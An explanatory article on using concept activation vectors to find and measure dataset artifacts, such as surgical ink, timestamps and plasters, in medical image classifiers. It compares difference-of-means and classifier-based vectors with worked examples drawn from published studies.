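# Concept activation vectors for dataset artifacts in medical image classifiers

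## What a concept activation vector is, and why artifacts matter in medical images

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents something a person can name, such as stripes, a ruler or a line of surgical ink. Researchers estimate it by comparing the numbers the network computes for images that show the thing with those it computes for images that don't. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to explain image classifiers in everyday terms. In medical imaging, researchers also use CAVs to represent image features that a classifier should ignore.

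Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers from the output of the layer before it. The list that a layer computes for one image is that image's activation at that layer. A layer with 512 units gives 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with 512 axes, and a CAV is an arrow in that space.

### Artifacts and shortcuts

A dataset artifact is an image feature that correlates with the label because of how the data was collected, and is not itself evidence of the diagnosis. One example is the gentian violet ink that doctors use to mark the skin near some lesions. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how these marks affect a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in the European market, using three sets of images of 130 lesions each. According to Healio's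 *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the marks raised the classifier's melanoma scores and the rate at which it mistook harmless moles for melanoma.

Doctors are more likely to mark a lesion that worries them, so photographs with ink will tend to contain more melanomas than photographs without it, even though ink is not a sign of cancer. A classifier can therefore lower its error during training by raising the melanoma score whenever ink appears. A prediction rule that relies on an artifact like this is called a shortcut. It works on new images from a similar collection but fails when someone has circled a harmless mole. Winkler and colleagues tested a finished product and showed that it responds to ink. The training photographs probably caused this response, but the test did not establish that.

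Some artifacts have nothing to do with medicine, as Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring medical AI safety*. A scanner's watermark is one example. Ink does have a medical meaning, but it has no causal bearing on the diagnosis. A plaster or a ruler has a clear outline, while a slight difference in brightness between two makes of scanner affects the whole image. The hospital where a scan was taken can also act as an artifact. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pahde and colleagues cite the study for the finding that networks trained to detect pneumonia could predict which hospital system a scan came from. This information helped the networks predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

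An artifact such as the hospital an image came from can't be outlined in the image, which is one reason to look for artifacts inside the network. The more familiar tool is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) observe in *Explaining Explainability* that even an accurate saliency map shows only where in the image the classifier's evidence is, not what it is.

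### Present, encoded, used

People easily confuse three claims about an artifact. The first is that it is present in the images, which can be checked by eye or, for brightness, by measurement. The second is that a layer encodes it, which means that the activations contain enough information to tell images with the artifact from images without it. The third is that the classifier uses it, which means that the prediction would change if the artifact's trace in the activation changed.

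Whether a network represents a concept and whether its prediction uses that concept are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. A layer may encode ink that later layers ignore, so detecting ink in the activations does not show that the classifier uses it as a shortcut. Nicolson and colleagues make the same distinction when they set out what a test dataset for explanation methods should reveal.

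Kim and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish whether an artifact is present in the images from whether a network uses it. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. The captions were a controlled artifact, meaning one that researchers insert themselves, so the same image can exist with and without it. In one version of the training set, the caption always named the right class. In the other versions, random words replaced some of the captions. The researchers trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise, and tested them on pictures without captions. If a network had relied on the captions, its accuracy should fall on these pictures.

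For cabs, accuracy without captions stayed high at every noise level, so the network was using the image of the vehicle even when the caption alone would have given the answer. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, which suggests that the network had depended on the captions when they were reliable. The same artifact in the same dataset therefore mattered far more for one class than for the other. When Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps from these networks and asked how much the picture and the caption each mattered, their answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

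### From two sets of images to a direction

Kim and colleagues' method starts with choosing a layer. The choice matters because they found that simple concepts such as colours were easy to recover from the activations at every depth of the network, while objects and people became easier to recover in later layers. Pahde and colleagues warn that there may be no layer that separates an artifact perfectly, and they tune the choice of layer like any other setting. Nicolson and colleagues argue that CAVs for the same concept in two different layers will not in general have the same effect on the rest of the network, so a result at one layer does not carry over to another.

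Next, the analyst collects an artifact set of images that show the artifact and a comparison set of images that don't. Kim and colleagues used random pictures for the comparison set, and for one of their concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. In medical work, the natural comparison set is other images of the same kind, such as photographs of lesions without ink.

The analyst then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer. In image classifiers, a layer often computes its values at many positions on a grid over the image. Kim and colleagues join all of these values into one long list, which keeps the information about position. Pahde and colleagues keep only each unit's largest value across the grid, which discards that information. This choice can affect what the CAV represents. Nicolson and colleagues show that examples with stripes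 only on the right can yield a CAV for stripes on the right, when the analyst wanted one for stripes in general. Similarly, if a ruler always lies along the lower edge of the photograph, the CAV could represent rulers in that position rather than rulers in general.

A linear classifier looks for weights $w$, one for each number in the activation $a$, and an offset $b$, such that $w \cdot a + b$ is positive for the artifact set and negative for the comparison set. (The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.) Real data seldom split cleanly, and Nicolson and colleagues put the usual accuracy of such classifiers at 80 to 95%. If the activation had only three numbers, the boundary between the two sides would be a flat plane. The CAV is the normal of that boundary, the arrow at a right angle to it that points to the artifact's side. Its entries are the weights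 $w$, usually rescaled so that the arrow has length 1. A CAV found this way is called a classifier-based CAV.

The main alternative, the difference-of-means CAV, needs no classifier. It is the mean activation of the artifact set minus the mean activation of the comparison set. It can point in a different direction from the classifier-based CAV because a classifier's weights also depend on distractors, which are variations in the activations unrelated to whether the artifact is present.

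### Ranking images by artifact score

The simplest use of a CAV is to sort images. The artifact score of an image $x$ is the projection of its activation $a(x)$ onto the CAV $v$:

$$s(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

Suppose a layer has three units and the CAV for ink is $v = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$, which has length 1. An image with activation $(3,\ 5,\ 1)$ scores $0.8 \times 3 + 0 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 3.0$. A second image, with activation $(1,\ 9,\ 1)$, scores only 1.4, because the CAV's middle component is zero and the 9 adds nothing. The score has no natural unit and is mainly useful for ranking images.

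Ranking images by a CAV can save human labour. Pahde and colleagues ranked skin photographs by a CAV for rulers and chest radiographs by a CAV for pacemakers, then looked at images near the top of the ranking that carried no artifact label. The examples did contain the artifact, which the annotators had missed. An analyst can correct such labels, fit the CAV again and repeat.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) and average precision both measure how well a ranking places artifact images above clean ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen artifact image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one about 0.5. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each artifact image in the ranking. The precision at an image is the share of artifact images among that image and all those ranked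 above it.

The two measures part company when the artifact is rare. Take 12 images, 2 of them with ink, and suppose that the ranking puts one clean image first, then the two with ink, then the other nine clean ones. Each ink image outranks 9 of the 10 clean images, so the AUROC is 0.90. The precision is 1/2 at the first ink image and 2/3 at the second, which gives an average precision of 0.58. Now make clean images ten times as common and keep their scores as they were:

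| | 2 ink images among 12 | 2 ink images among 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images ranked above both | 1 | 10 |
| AUROC | 18/20 = 0.90 | 180/200 = 0.90 |
| Precision at the two ink images | 1/2 and 2/3 | 1/11 and 2/12 |
| Average precision | 0.58 | 0.13 |

The CAV is no worse than before at telling ink from clean skin, but someone working through the list must now look at ten clean photographs before the first one with ink. Unlike AUROC, average precision reflects this extra work.

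### Measuring whether the prediction uses the artifact

A high artifact score is evidence that the layer encodes something about the artifact. To ask about use, Kim and colleagues nudge the activation a little way along the CAV and observe what happens to the output. Write $h_k$ for the rest of the network, from the chosen layer up to the raw score for class $k$. The directional derivative is the rate at which that score changes:

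$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the class score rises as each number in the activation increases on its own. Suppose that for the first image, with activation $(3,\ 5,\ 1)$, the gradient of the melanoma score is $(0.5,\ 2,\ -0.1)$. The directional derivative is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 2 + 0.6 \times (-0.1) = 0.34$, so a little more ink in the activation raises the melanoma score. A second classifier with the same early layers but different later ones might have a gradient of $(0.3,\ 2,\ -0.4)$ at the same point. Its directional derivative is $0.24 - 0.24 = 0$, so a small change along the CAV has no effect on its prediction, even though the artifact score is still 3.0.

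Kim and colleagues sum up a whole class with the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), the share of the class's images for which the derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ with } S_k(x) > 0}{\text{number of images of class } k}$$

If 150 of 200 melanoma images have a positive derivative, the TCAV score is 0.75. Only the sign counts, so derivatives of 0.34 and 0.0001 contribute equally, and a high score doesn't necessarily mean a large influence. If the chosen layer feeds directly into a linear output, the gradient is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1, so even a score of 1 is weak evidence that the artifact matters much.

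Kim and colleagues also point out that any two sets of images, even random ones, will produce a CAV and therefore a TCAV score. Scores for random directions should average 0.5, because reversing a direction turns a score of 0.75 into 0.25. They therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and use a t-test to check whether the resulting scores differ from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple hypotheses. Nicolson and colleagues describe the test as comparing the scores of CAVs with those of random vectors. In one layer of a network that recognises zebras, the concept "dotted" had a high TCAV score but failed the test.

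The procedure is reasonably good at ruling out a direction that depends on one random selection of comparison images, but poor at detecting the influence of a feature that the artifact images share, because only the comparison images change from run to run. If every photograph in the ink set came from the same clinic, that clinic's lighting could shape all 500 CAVs, and they would still look consistent in the t-test.

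Kim and colleagues also applied the score to a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on a scale from 0 to 4. For mild cases (grade 1), the TCAV score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate cases (grade 2), and the classifier often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight in mild cases.

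Researchers can also use a CAV to correct a model that relies on an artifact. One method removes the part of each activation that lies along the CAV before the activation reaches the later layers. Another trains the network further with a penalty on the directional derivative, so that the output becomes less sensitive to the artifact. Either method may also remove medically valid information that shares the direction with the artifact, which Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage.

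### Two datasets and one question

Research on artifacts in medical images often uses two public collections. One is ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 close-up skin images in eight diagnostic categories that the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) released for a competition in 2019. Melanomas make up 18% of the images and ordinary moles 51%, by the count in *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022). The set combines several older collections that differ in resolution and cropping (Steppan and Hanke, *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning*, 2021).

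The other collection, CheXpert (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), contains 224,316 chest radiographs of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. A rule-based program extracted labels for 14 observations from the radiologists' written reports. The label for support devices is positive in 56% of the training studies.

In collections with such histories, an artifact usually occurs together with other differences between images. Suppose an analyst contrasts skin photographs that show a ruler with photographs that do not. Rulers may be more common in one of the older collections, or beside larger lesions, in which case the two sets also differ in resolution or lesion size. A feature other than the artifact that is more common in one set than in the other is called a confound. The linear classifier receives only the activations and a label for which set each image belongs to. Nothing in that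 input identifies the ruler as the intended difference, so any difference that helps separate the sets can influence the weights.

A CAV is a direction that separates two sets of images, and it is usually named after the artifact set. Nicolson and colleagues remark that this practice assumes the name is a complete and accurate description of the vector. Kim and colleagues give an early reason to doubt that assumption. They fitted a CAV to pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties that executives may wear. The "CEO" CAV was probably measuring clothing, at least in part.

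## A timestamp added to skin images: classifier weights against the difference of means

An analyst can't directly check whether a CAV for a real ruler or plaster points the right way, because there is no second photograph of the same lesion in the same light without the object. Adding an artifact to existing images makes this check possible. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) added timestamps to skin photographs from ISIC 2019 and tested whether the weights of a linear classifier or the difference of means comes closer to the change that a timestamp makes in the activations. The classifiers were better at separating images with and without timestamps, but their weights matched the direction of that change less closely, which follows from what a linear classifier optimises.

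### Two artifacts with a known answer

The researchers added the timestamp to 1% of the melanoma photographs, about 45 images, and to no other class, so a classifier could use it as a shortcut. For an artifact with no specific location in the image, they used 12,611 radiographs of children's hands, from which a network estimates bone age. They divided the ages into five bands of just under four years each and brightened 20% of the images in the middle band (92 to 137 months).

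In both datasets they could produce the same image in two versions, $x_i^+$ with the artifact and $x_i^-$ without it. The true direction for image $i$ is the difference between the two activations:

$$h_i = a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)$$

The lesion, hair and lighting are the same in both versions, so the timestamp alone accounts for the difference. Pahde and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between a CAV and each $h_i$, then average over all images. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle.

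### Why the two estimators disagree

Suppose that every activation at the chosen layer is a sum of three parts:

$$a = m + t\,p + e$$

Here $m$ is the average activation of clean images, and $t$ is 1 for images with the timestamp and 0 for those without it. The artifact's pattern $p$ is what the timestamp adds to the activation. The noise $e$ averages zero and has the same distribution in both sets. It covers every distractor, such as hair, skin tone or lesion size. The covariance matrix $S$ of the noise lists how much each unit varies and how strongly each pair of units varies together.

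The mean of the artifact set is $m + p$ plus sampling noise, and the mean of the comparison set is $m$ plus sampling noise. The difference of means is therefore $p$ plus an error that shrinks as the sets grow. The covariance $S$ affects how quickly the error shrinks, but not the vector the difference approaches. The two sets don't need to be the same size.

For the classifier, take linear discriminant analysis, which is the best possible rule when the noise is Gaussian and has the same covariance in both sets. It scores each image by $w \cdot a$. The mean scores of the two sets lie $w \cdot p$ apart, and within each set the scores have variance $w^\top S w$. Good separation means a wide gap relative to the spread, so the discriminant maximises

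$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot p)^2}{w^\top S w}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $Sw \propto p$, so $w \propto S^{-1}p$. The two estimators give the same direction if all units vary equally and independently, but there is little reason to expect this in a real layer.

A layer with two units is enough to show the disagreement. Let $p = (1, 0)$, so that only the first unit reacts to the timestamp. Let the noise in each unit have variance 1 and the covariance between them be 0.8, perhaps because both units react to hair. Then

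$$S^{-1}p = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The classifier gives a large negative weight to the second unit, which doesn't react to timestamps. This is useful because the second unit measures how much of the first unit's value is due to hair. Put the average clean image at $(0, 0)$ and take two images with activations $(0.9,\ 0.9)$ and $(0.9,\ -0.1)$. The first unit has the same activation for both, but the classifier scores them at 0.18 and 0.98. Since clean images average 0 and timestamped images average 1, it classifies the first image as clean and the second as timestamped.

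| | Difference of means | Linear discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ -0.8)$ |
| Angle to the true pattern | 0° | 39° |
| Gap between the mean scores | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation within a set | 1 | 0.6 |
| AUROC with Gaussian noise | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The classifier has a higher AUROC because its weight vector points 39° away from the timestamp direction. The vector is useful for detecting timestamps, but moving an activation along it would remove hair as well as add a timestamp. In two dimensions, this angular error stays below 45° when the units have equal variances, but it can approach 90° if the first unit varies much more than the second.

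### The same mistake in brain recordings

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described this problem in neuroimaging before anyone pointed it out for CAVs. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, they give the example of two sensors on a patient. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best linear classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$. A reader who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the signal is present at both sensors, and a surgeon who relied on this could remove the wrong tissue. A device that helps a paralysed patient communicate, however, needs exactly this subtraction, because it removes the heartbeat.

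Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter and the direction in which the signal appears a pattern, hence the names filter-CAV and pattern-CAV. For a single signal, they convert the filter to a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of the data. In the two-unit case, $S$ times $(1, -0.8)$ is $(0.36, 0)$, which points along the timestamp again. For the linear discriminant, this conversion always gives the difference of means, so an analyst who already has the labels gains nothing by fitting the classifier first.

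Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, only partly corrected the filter in simulations by Haufe and colleagues. They simulated 100 datasets from a grid of 64 sensors, in which a distractor overlapped with a much weaker signal. Without a penalty, the classifier's weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. A penalty that sets many weights to zero raised this to 0.65, and one that shrinks all the weights raised it to 0.76. The converted patterns and the simple covariance between each sensor and the label all reached 0.96 or more. Every filter also had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained no signal, consistently enough across repetitions to pass a significance test, so a statistically significant weight can still be misleading.

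### Support vector machines, penalties and scale

Analysts rarely fit a CAV with the plain linear discriminant, so the formula $S^{-1}p$ applies only approximately to most published ones. Ordinary least squares on the set labels gives the same direction, and with Gaussian noise of equal covariance, logistic regression without a penalty approaches it as the sets grow. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights with strength $\lambda$, which amounts to adding $\lambda$ to every variance in Haufe and colleagues' formula before inverting. In the two-unit case, $\lambda = 1$ gives a direction of $(1, -0.4)$, which is 22° off, and $\lambda = 9$ gives $(1, -0.08)$, less than 5° off. With an extremely heavy penalty, ridge regression returns the difference of means. However, analysts normally choose the penalty that best separates held-out images, and this favours the tilt because the tilt improves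 separation. Lasso regression penalises the absolute size of the weights, so it produces a CAV with few non-zero entries, but some of those can still belong to units that only cancel noise.

A support vector machine (SVM), the most common choice for CAVs, finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets. Images far from the boundary on the correct side don't affect it, so the weights depend on where the sets come close to each other and not on the whole covariance. Pahde and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression with correlated noise in the units, a tilted direction does better on average than the true one. Their proof for SVMs assumes a large sample and a plane that separates the sets perfectly. These assumptions conflict under Gaussian noise, because a larger sample is more likely to include an image on the wrong side of the plane, so the evidence about SVMs comes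 mainly from the experiments.

Even when the units' noise is uncorrelated, differences in scale can turn the classifier's direction away from the artifact's pattern. Suppose two units react equally to the timestamp, $p = (1, 1)$, and have independent noise of variance 1. The classifier then points along $(1, 1)$, which matches the pattern. If the first unit's values are multiplied by 10, the pattern becomes $(10, 1)$, but the classifier needs only a tenth of the old weight on that unit, so its direction becomes $(0.1, 1)$. The two directions are now 79° apart, although the classifier sorts the images exactly as before. The first component of the difference of means is also multiplied by 10, so the difference of means still points along the pattern.

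Pahde and colleagues point out that people who fit CAVs commonly skip rescaling the units. When the researchers rescaled them, the classifier-based CAVs came closer to the true direction at the last convolutional layer of their networks, but the difference-of-means CAV was still closer.

### Results in trained networks

The main experiments use VGG16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers, which Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned on each dataset. The difference-of-means CAV was significantly better aligned with the true direction than the SVM's CAV in all 13 layers, for both the timestamp and the brightness shift. The SVM did better on AUROC. The pattern was similar for lasso, ridge and logistic regression and for six other convolutional networks. The brightness result is useful because a change to the whole image might have behaved differently from a few printed digits.

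To find the cause, the researchers took the units with the largest entries in each timestamp CAV and displayed the image regions that mattered most to those units. For the difference-of-means CAVs, most of these regions contained the timestamp. The top units in the classifier-based CAVs also included some that reacted to unrelated features. The researchers separately checked which units differed most from the true direction. As the scaling argument predicts, the classifier-based CAVs were furthest off in the units whose activations varied most, while the difference-of-means CAVs showed no such relation.

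When Pahde and colleagues used fewer timestamp images for fitting, the difference of means remained more precise than the classifier weights, and the gap widened. This is plausible given how many numbers each method has to estimate. For a layer with 512 units, the difference of means requires 512 numbers. The linear discriminant also depends on the covariance matrix, which has 131,328 distinct entries, and a few dozen artifact images provide very little information about most of them. When there are fewer images than units, many different planes will usually separate the two sets without error, and the penalty largely determines which one defines the CAV. In Pahde and colleagues' two-dimensional simulations, the SVM's direction also changed with the random seed when the sets overlapped.

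Label errors had a similar effect. As the researchers put more clean images into the artifact set to simulate labelling mistakes, the classifier-based CAVs deteriorated quickly and the difference-of-means CAV hardly changed. If a random fifth of the artifact set is actually clean, the mean of the set moves a fifth of the way towards the clean mean, and the difference becomes $0.8p$, which has the same direction as $p$. In an SVM, the loss for an image grows with the image's distance on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few badly placed images can rotate the boundary. Since annotators do miss rulers and pacemakers, the difference of means has a practical advantage, although real labelling mistakes are less random than simulated ones.

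The researchers also tried finding directions without labels, by factorising the activations. The best of these directions for the timestamp was closer to the true direction than the SVM's CAV was, but further from it than the difference of means. The method returns many directions, and picking the best one requires a person or a known answer.

### How a tilted direction gives a false TCAV score

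A tilt matters most when someone uses the CAV to test whether a model relies on the artifact. Pahde and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two inputs and two classes, A and B. Its score for class A rises along $(1, -1)$. Some class A images contain an artifact that shifts them along $(1, 1)$. This direction is perpendicular to $(1, -1)$, so the artifact does not affect the score.

The numbers from the two-unit example carry over. Let the noise along $(1, 1)$ and the noise along $(1, -1)$ have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The classifier-based CAV is then

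$$(1, 1) - 0.8 \times (1, -1) = (0.2,\ 1.8)$$

and the directional derivative of the class A score is $0.2 \times 1 + 1.8 \times (-1) = -1.6$. The model is linear, so the derivative is the same for every image and the TCAV score is 0. Taken at face value, this means that the artifact lowers the class A score in every single image. If the correlation is $-0.8$ instead, the CAV is $(1.8,\ 0.2)$, the derivative is $+1.6$ and the TCAV score is 1. Neither the model nor the artifact has changed, only the distractor.

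With the difference of means, the derivative is zero apart from sampling error, which can be positive or negative, so the TCAV scores average 0.5 over repeated fits. In their simulation, Pahde and colleagues rotated the distractor through 180 degrees. The sensitivity stayed at zero when measured with the difference of means, but rose and fell with the angle when measured with the classifier.

The t-test that Kim and colleagues recommend wouldn't detect this error, because the correlated noise tilts the CAV in about the same direction in every fit.

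### A check with artificial birds

Nobody knows the correct TCAV score for a trained network in advance, so Pahde and colleagues built a dataset that leaves little doubt about what it should be. They used FunnyBirds, a program that draws cartoon birds from interchangeable parts, to make ten classes. Each class is defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape or a red wing, and all the other parts are chosen at random for each picture. A network that classifies these birds well has to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. The researchers report the score's distance from 0.5, and the best possible distance is also 0.5.

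In the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and of a newer network, EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means reached 0.5 on average over the ten classes. The classifier-based CAVs did not reach 0.5, so they understated how much the networks depended on the parts. Accuracy and significance tests did not reveal this error, since most of the linear classifiers behind these CAVs were over 90% accurate on new images and nearly all of the scores were significantly different from chance.

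In ResNet18, all the estimators reached the perfect score. Pahde and colleagues explain the difference from VGG16 by which image positions contribute to the sensitivity. At the last convolutional layer, an image's sensitivity is a sum over a grid of positions. In VGG16, only the positions around the defining part should contribute, and the noise that a classifier-based CAV picks up elsewhere can outweigh them. For some wings, this noise made the total negative. In ResNet18, sensitivity to the part was positive across the whole $7 \times 7$ grid, so there were no irrelevant positions to add noise. ResNeXt50 and ReXNet100 behaved similarly. The harm from a tilted CAV therefore depends on the network as well as the estimator, and an analyst who tried both estimators only on ResNet18 would see no difference in the score.

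Measuring the distance from 0.5 also treats a TCAV score of 0 as being as good as a score of 1. But a defining part should raise the score of its class, and a TCAV score of 0 means the sign is wrong for every image. The networks use every part they are tested on, so the tests on birds can reveal missed influences but not false alarms. The evidence about false alarms comes from the two-dimensional example.

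### Where the advantage ends

The difference of means aligns better with the true direction partly because of how that direction is defined. An image's true direction is the difference between its activations with and without the artifact, and the difference of means estimates the average of these differences if the artifact set and the comparison set are otherwise alike. The definition is sensible for TCAV, where moving along the CAV is supposed to correspond to adding the artifact to the picture. The experiments also show that the estimate is good with separate, unpaired images and that the classifiers' error in real networks is large enough to measure in every layer, neither of which the definition guarantees.

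The true direction also varies from image to image. A timestamp over pale skin may change the activations differently from one over a dark lesion, but the model $a = m + tp + e$ uses the same $p$ for every image. If the true direction lay 30° to one side of an axis for half the images and 30° to the other side for the rest, no single vector could have an average cosine similarity with the true directions above 0.87. A low average can therefore mean that the CAV is poor, that the artifact has no single direction, or both.

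More important for medical data is the assumption that the noise has the same distribution in both sets. It holds for distractors but fails for confounds. Suppose that a feature with pattern $q$ is present in a share $r_1$ of the artifact set and a share $r_0$ of the comparison set. The difference of means then estimates

$$p + (r_1 - r_0)\,q$$

and larger sets don't help, because the second term isn't sampling error. Haufe and colleagues say as much about their patterns, which also pick up any other process that is correlated with the one under study. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) report that CAVs for "beard" and "necktie", fitted to photographs of celebrities, come out similar because the two often appear together in pictures of men.

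The timestamp experiment may contain such a confound. All of the timestamps were on melanomas, but Pahde and colleagues define the comparison set only as images without the concept, so it may have included other lesions. If it was drawn from the whole collection, only about 18% of its images were melanomas, and the difference of means would estimate the timestamp's pattern plus 0.82 times the average difference between melanomas and other lesions. The paired true direction doesn't include that second term, so the alignment results would understate how good the estimator can be with a matched comparison set. The same concern applies to the bright radiographs, which all came from one age band.

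With a confound, the ranking of the two estimators can even reverse. Take $p = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0, 1)$, let the noise in each unit be independent with variance 0.1, and let the confounding feature appear in 80% of the artifact set and 20% of the comparison set. The difference of means is $(1, 0.6)$, which is 31° from $p$. Within each set, some images have the feature and others don't, which adds $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ to the variance of the second unit. The linear discriminant divides each unit's difference by its variance, which gives the second unit less weight. It points along $(1/0.1,\ 0.6/0.26)$, only 13° from $p$. So the advantage of the difference of means holds for sets that differ only in the artifact, and a controlled experiment comes much closer to this than a hospital archive.

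### Detecting an artifact and representing it

The classifier-based CAV is better for finding images with timestamps. The artifact score only has to rank those images highest, and cancelling the effect of hair or skin tone helps it do so. Pahde and colleagues also recommend classifier-based CAVs for this kind of task. Their example is a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image for a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores.

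The difference of means is the better default when the direction itself must represent the artifact, as in a TCAV score or model correction. In model correction, it mostly left the researchers' convolutional networks less dependent on the artifact. For this method, the comparison images should match the artifact images in diagnosis and, as far as possible, in everything else. Both CAVs come from the same recorded activations, so an analyst can use the classifier to find artifact images that the annotators missed, move them to the correct set, and then take the difference of means.

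## Coloured plasters beside benign moles: an artifact found in only one class

Some of the skin photographs in ISIC 2019 show a brightly coloured plaster next to the lesion. According to the labels researchers use, plasters appear only beside melanocytic nevi, or ordinary moles. A classifier that treats a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a melanoma with a plaster beside it. The plasters also make a CAV harder to estimate. Every image in the artifact set shows a nevus, so the difference between this set and the comparison set can include the difference between nevi and other lesions.

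### Finding an artifact by clustering explanations

The plaster labels come from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* by Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), who describe the plasters as a known problem of the dataset. The title refers to a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. To find artifacts that nobody has noticed yet, they extend spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. SpRAy groups the images of one class according to which features contributed to the network's prediction.

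The analysis starts with a heatmap for each image. Anders and colleagues compute the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the class score at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, and the total stays the same throughout. The analyst then links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. From these links, SpRAy computes a short list of coordinates for every image, so that images with many links between them end up close together. (The coordinates are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, hence "spectral".)

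A standard clustering algorithm then divides the images into groups, and a person inspects the groups that lie far from the rest. If all the images in one group carry the same watermark and the heatmaps highlight it, those images become the artifact set.

An experiment by Anders and colleagues suggests that looking for unusual activations, though simpler, can miss this kind of artifact. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. They scored every aeroplane picture by how far its activation lay from the class average along the direction of greatest variation. The score ranked patched pictures above unpatched ones hardly better than chance. When they instead added the patch to pictures of other things and labelled them as aeroplanes, those pictures could be identified perfectly by their scores. A patched aeroplane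 still has the ordinary features of an aeroplane, so its activation doesn't stand out. The same may be true of an ordinary mole with a plaster beside it.

SpRAy misses some artifacts too. Anders and colleagues made ten versions of a dataset of handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the images of a different digit in each version, and trained a network on each. The clustering did not reveal the artifact for the digit 8, although that network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8. In the "swimming trunks" class of ImageNet photographs, the two most distinct groups were valid examples, and the artifact, bare male torsos, appeared only in the third. A person therefore has to look beyond the most distinct group and decide which groups are artifacts.

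Pahde and colleagues later applied SpRAy to the nevus class of ISIC 2019 and found a group of photographs with plasters. They clustered relevance scores from a layer inside the network, because plasters can lie on any side of a mole and pixel heatmaps match only if the artifact is in about the same place in each image.

Searching class by class could also affect which classes an artifact is labelled in. A plaster beside a melanoma would count as evidence against the correct class, but one or two such photographs wouldn't form a group, so the search could miss them. Anders and colleagues state that the plasters occur only in the nevus class, whereas Pahde and colleagues say in their introduction that they occur predominantly beside benign lesions. An analyst can check for plasters in the other classes by ranking those images by artifact score and inspecting the highest-scoring ones.

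### How nevi get into the direction

The last section gave the difference of means as $p + (r_1 - r_0)\,q$ when a second feature, with direction $q$, has frequency $r_1$ in the artifact set and $r_0$ in the comparison set. For the plasters, this follows from arithmetic alone, without any assumption about how features combine in an activation. Let $A$ be the mean activation of nevi with plasters, $N$ that of nevi without plasters, and $O$ that of all other lesions. If a share $r_0$ of the comparison set consists of nevi, its mean is $r_0 N + (1 - r_0)\,O$, and the difference of means is

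$$A - \big(r_0 N + (1 - r_0)\,O\big) = (A - N) + (1 - r_0)(N - O)$$

The term $A - N$ compares nevi with nevi and plays the role of $p$. The term $N - O$ is the average difference between nevi and other lesions, which is $q$. Since every plaster is beside a nevus, $r_1 = 1$. Nevi make up 51% of ISIC 2019, so a comparison set drawn from the whole collection adds about half of the nevus direction:

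| Comparison images without plasters | Share of nevi | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Other lesions only | 0 | $p + q$ |
| Equal numbers from all eight classes | 0.125 | $p + 0.875\,q$ |
| All classes as they occur in ISIC 2019 | 0.51 | $p + 0.49\,q$ |
| Nevi only | 1 | $p$ |

Balancing the classes may look like a precaution, but here it makes the confound worse because it reduces the share of nevi in the comparison set. (It also changes the mix of other lesions, so the $q$ in that row is slightly different.)

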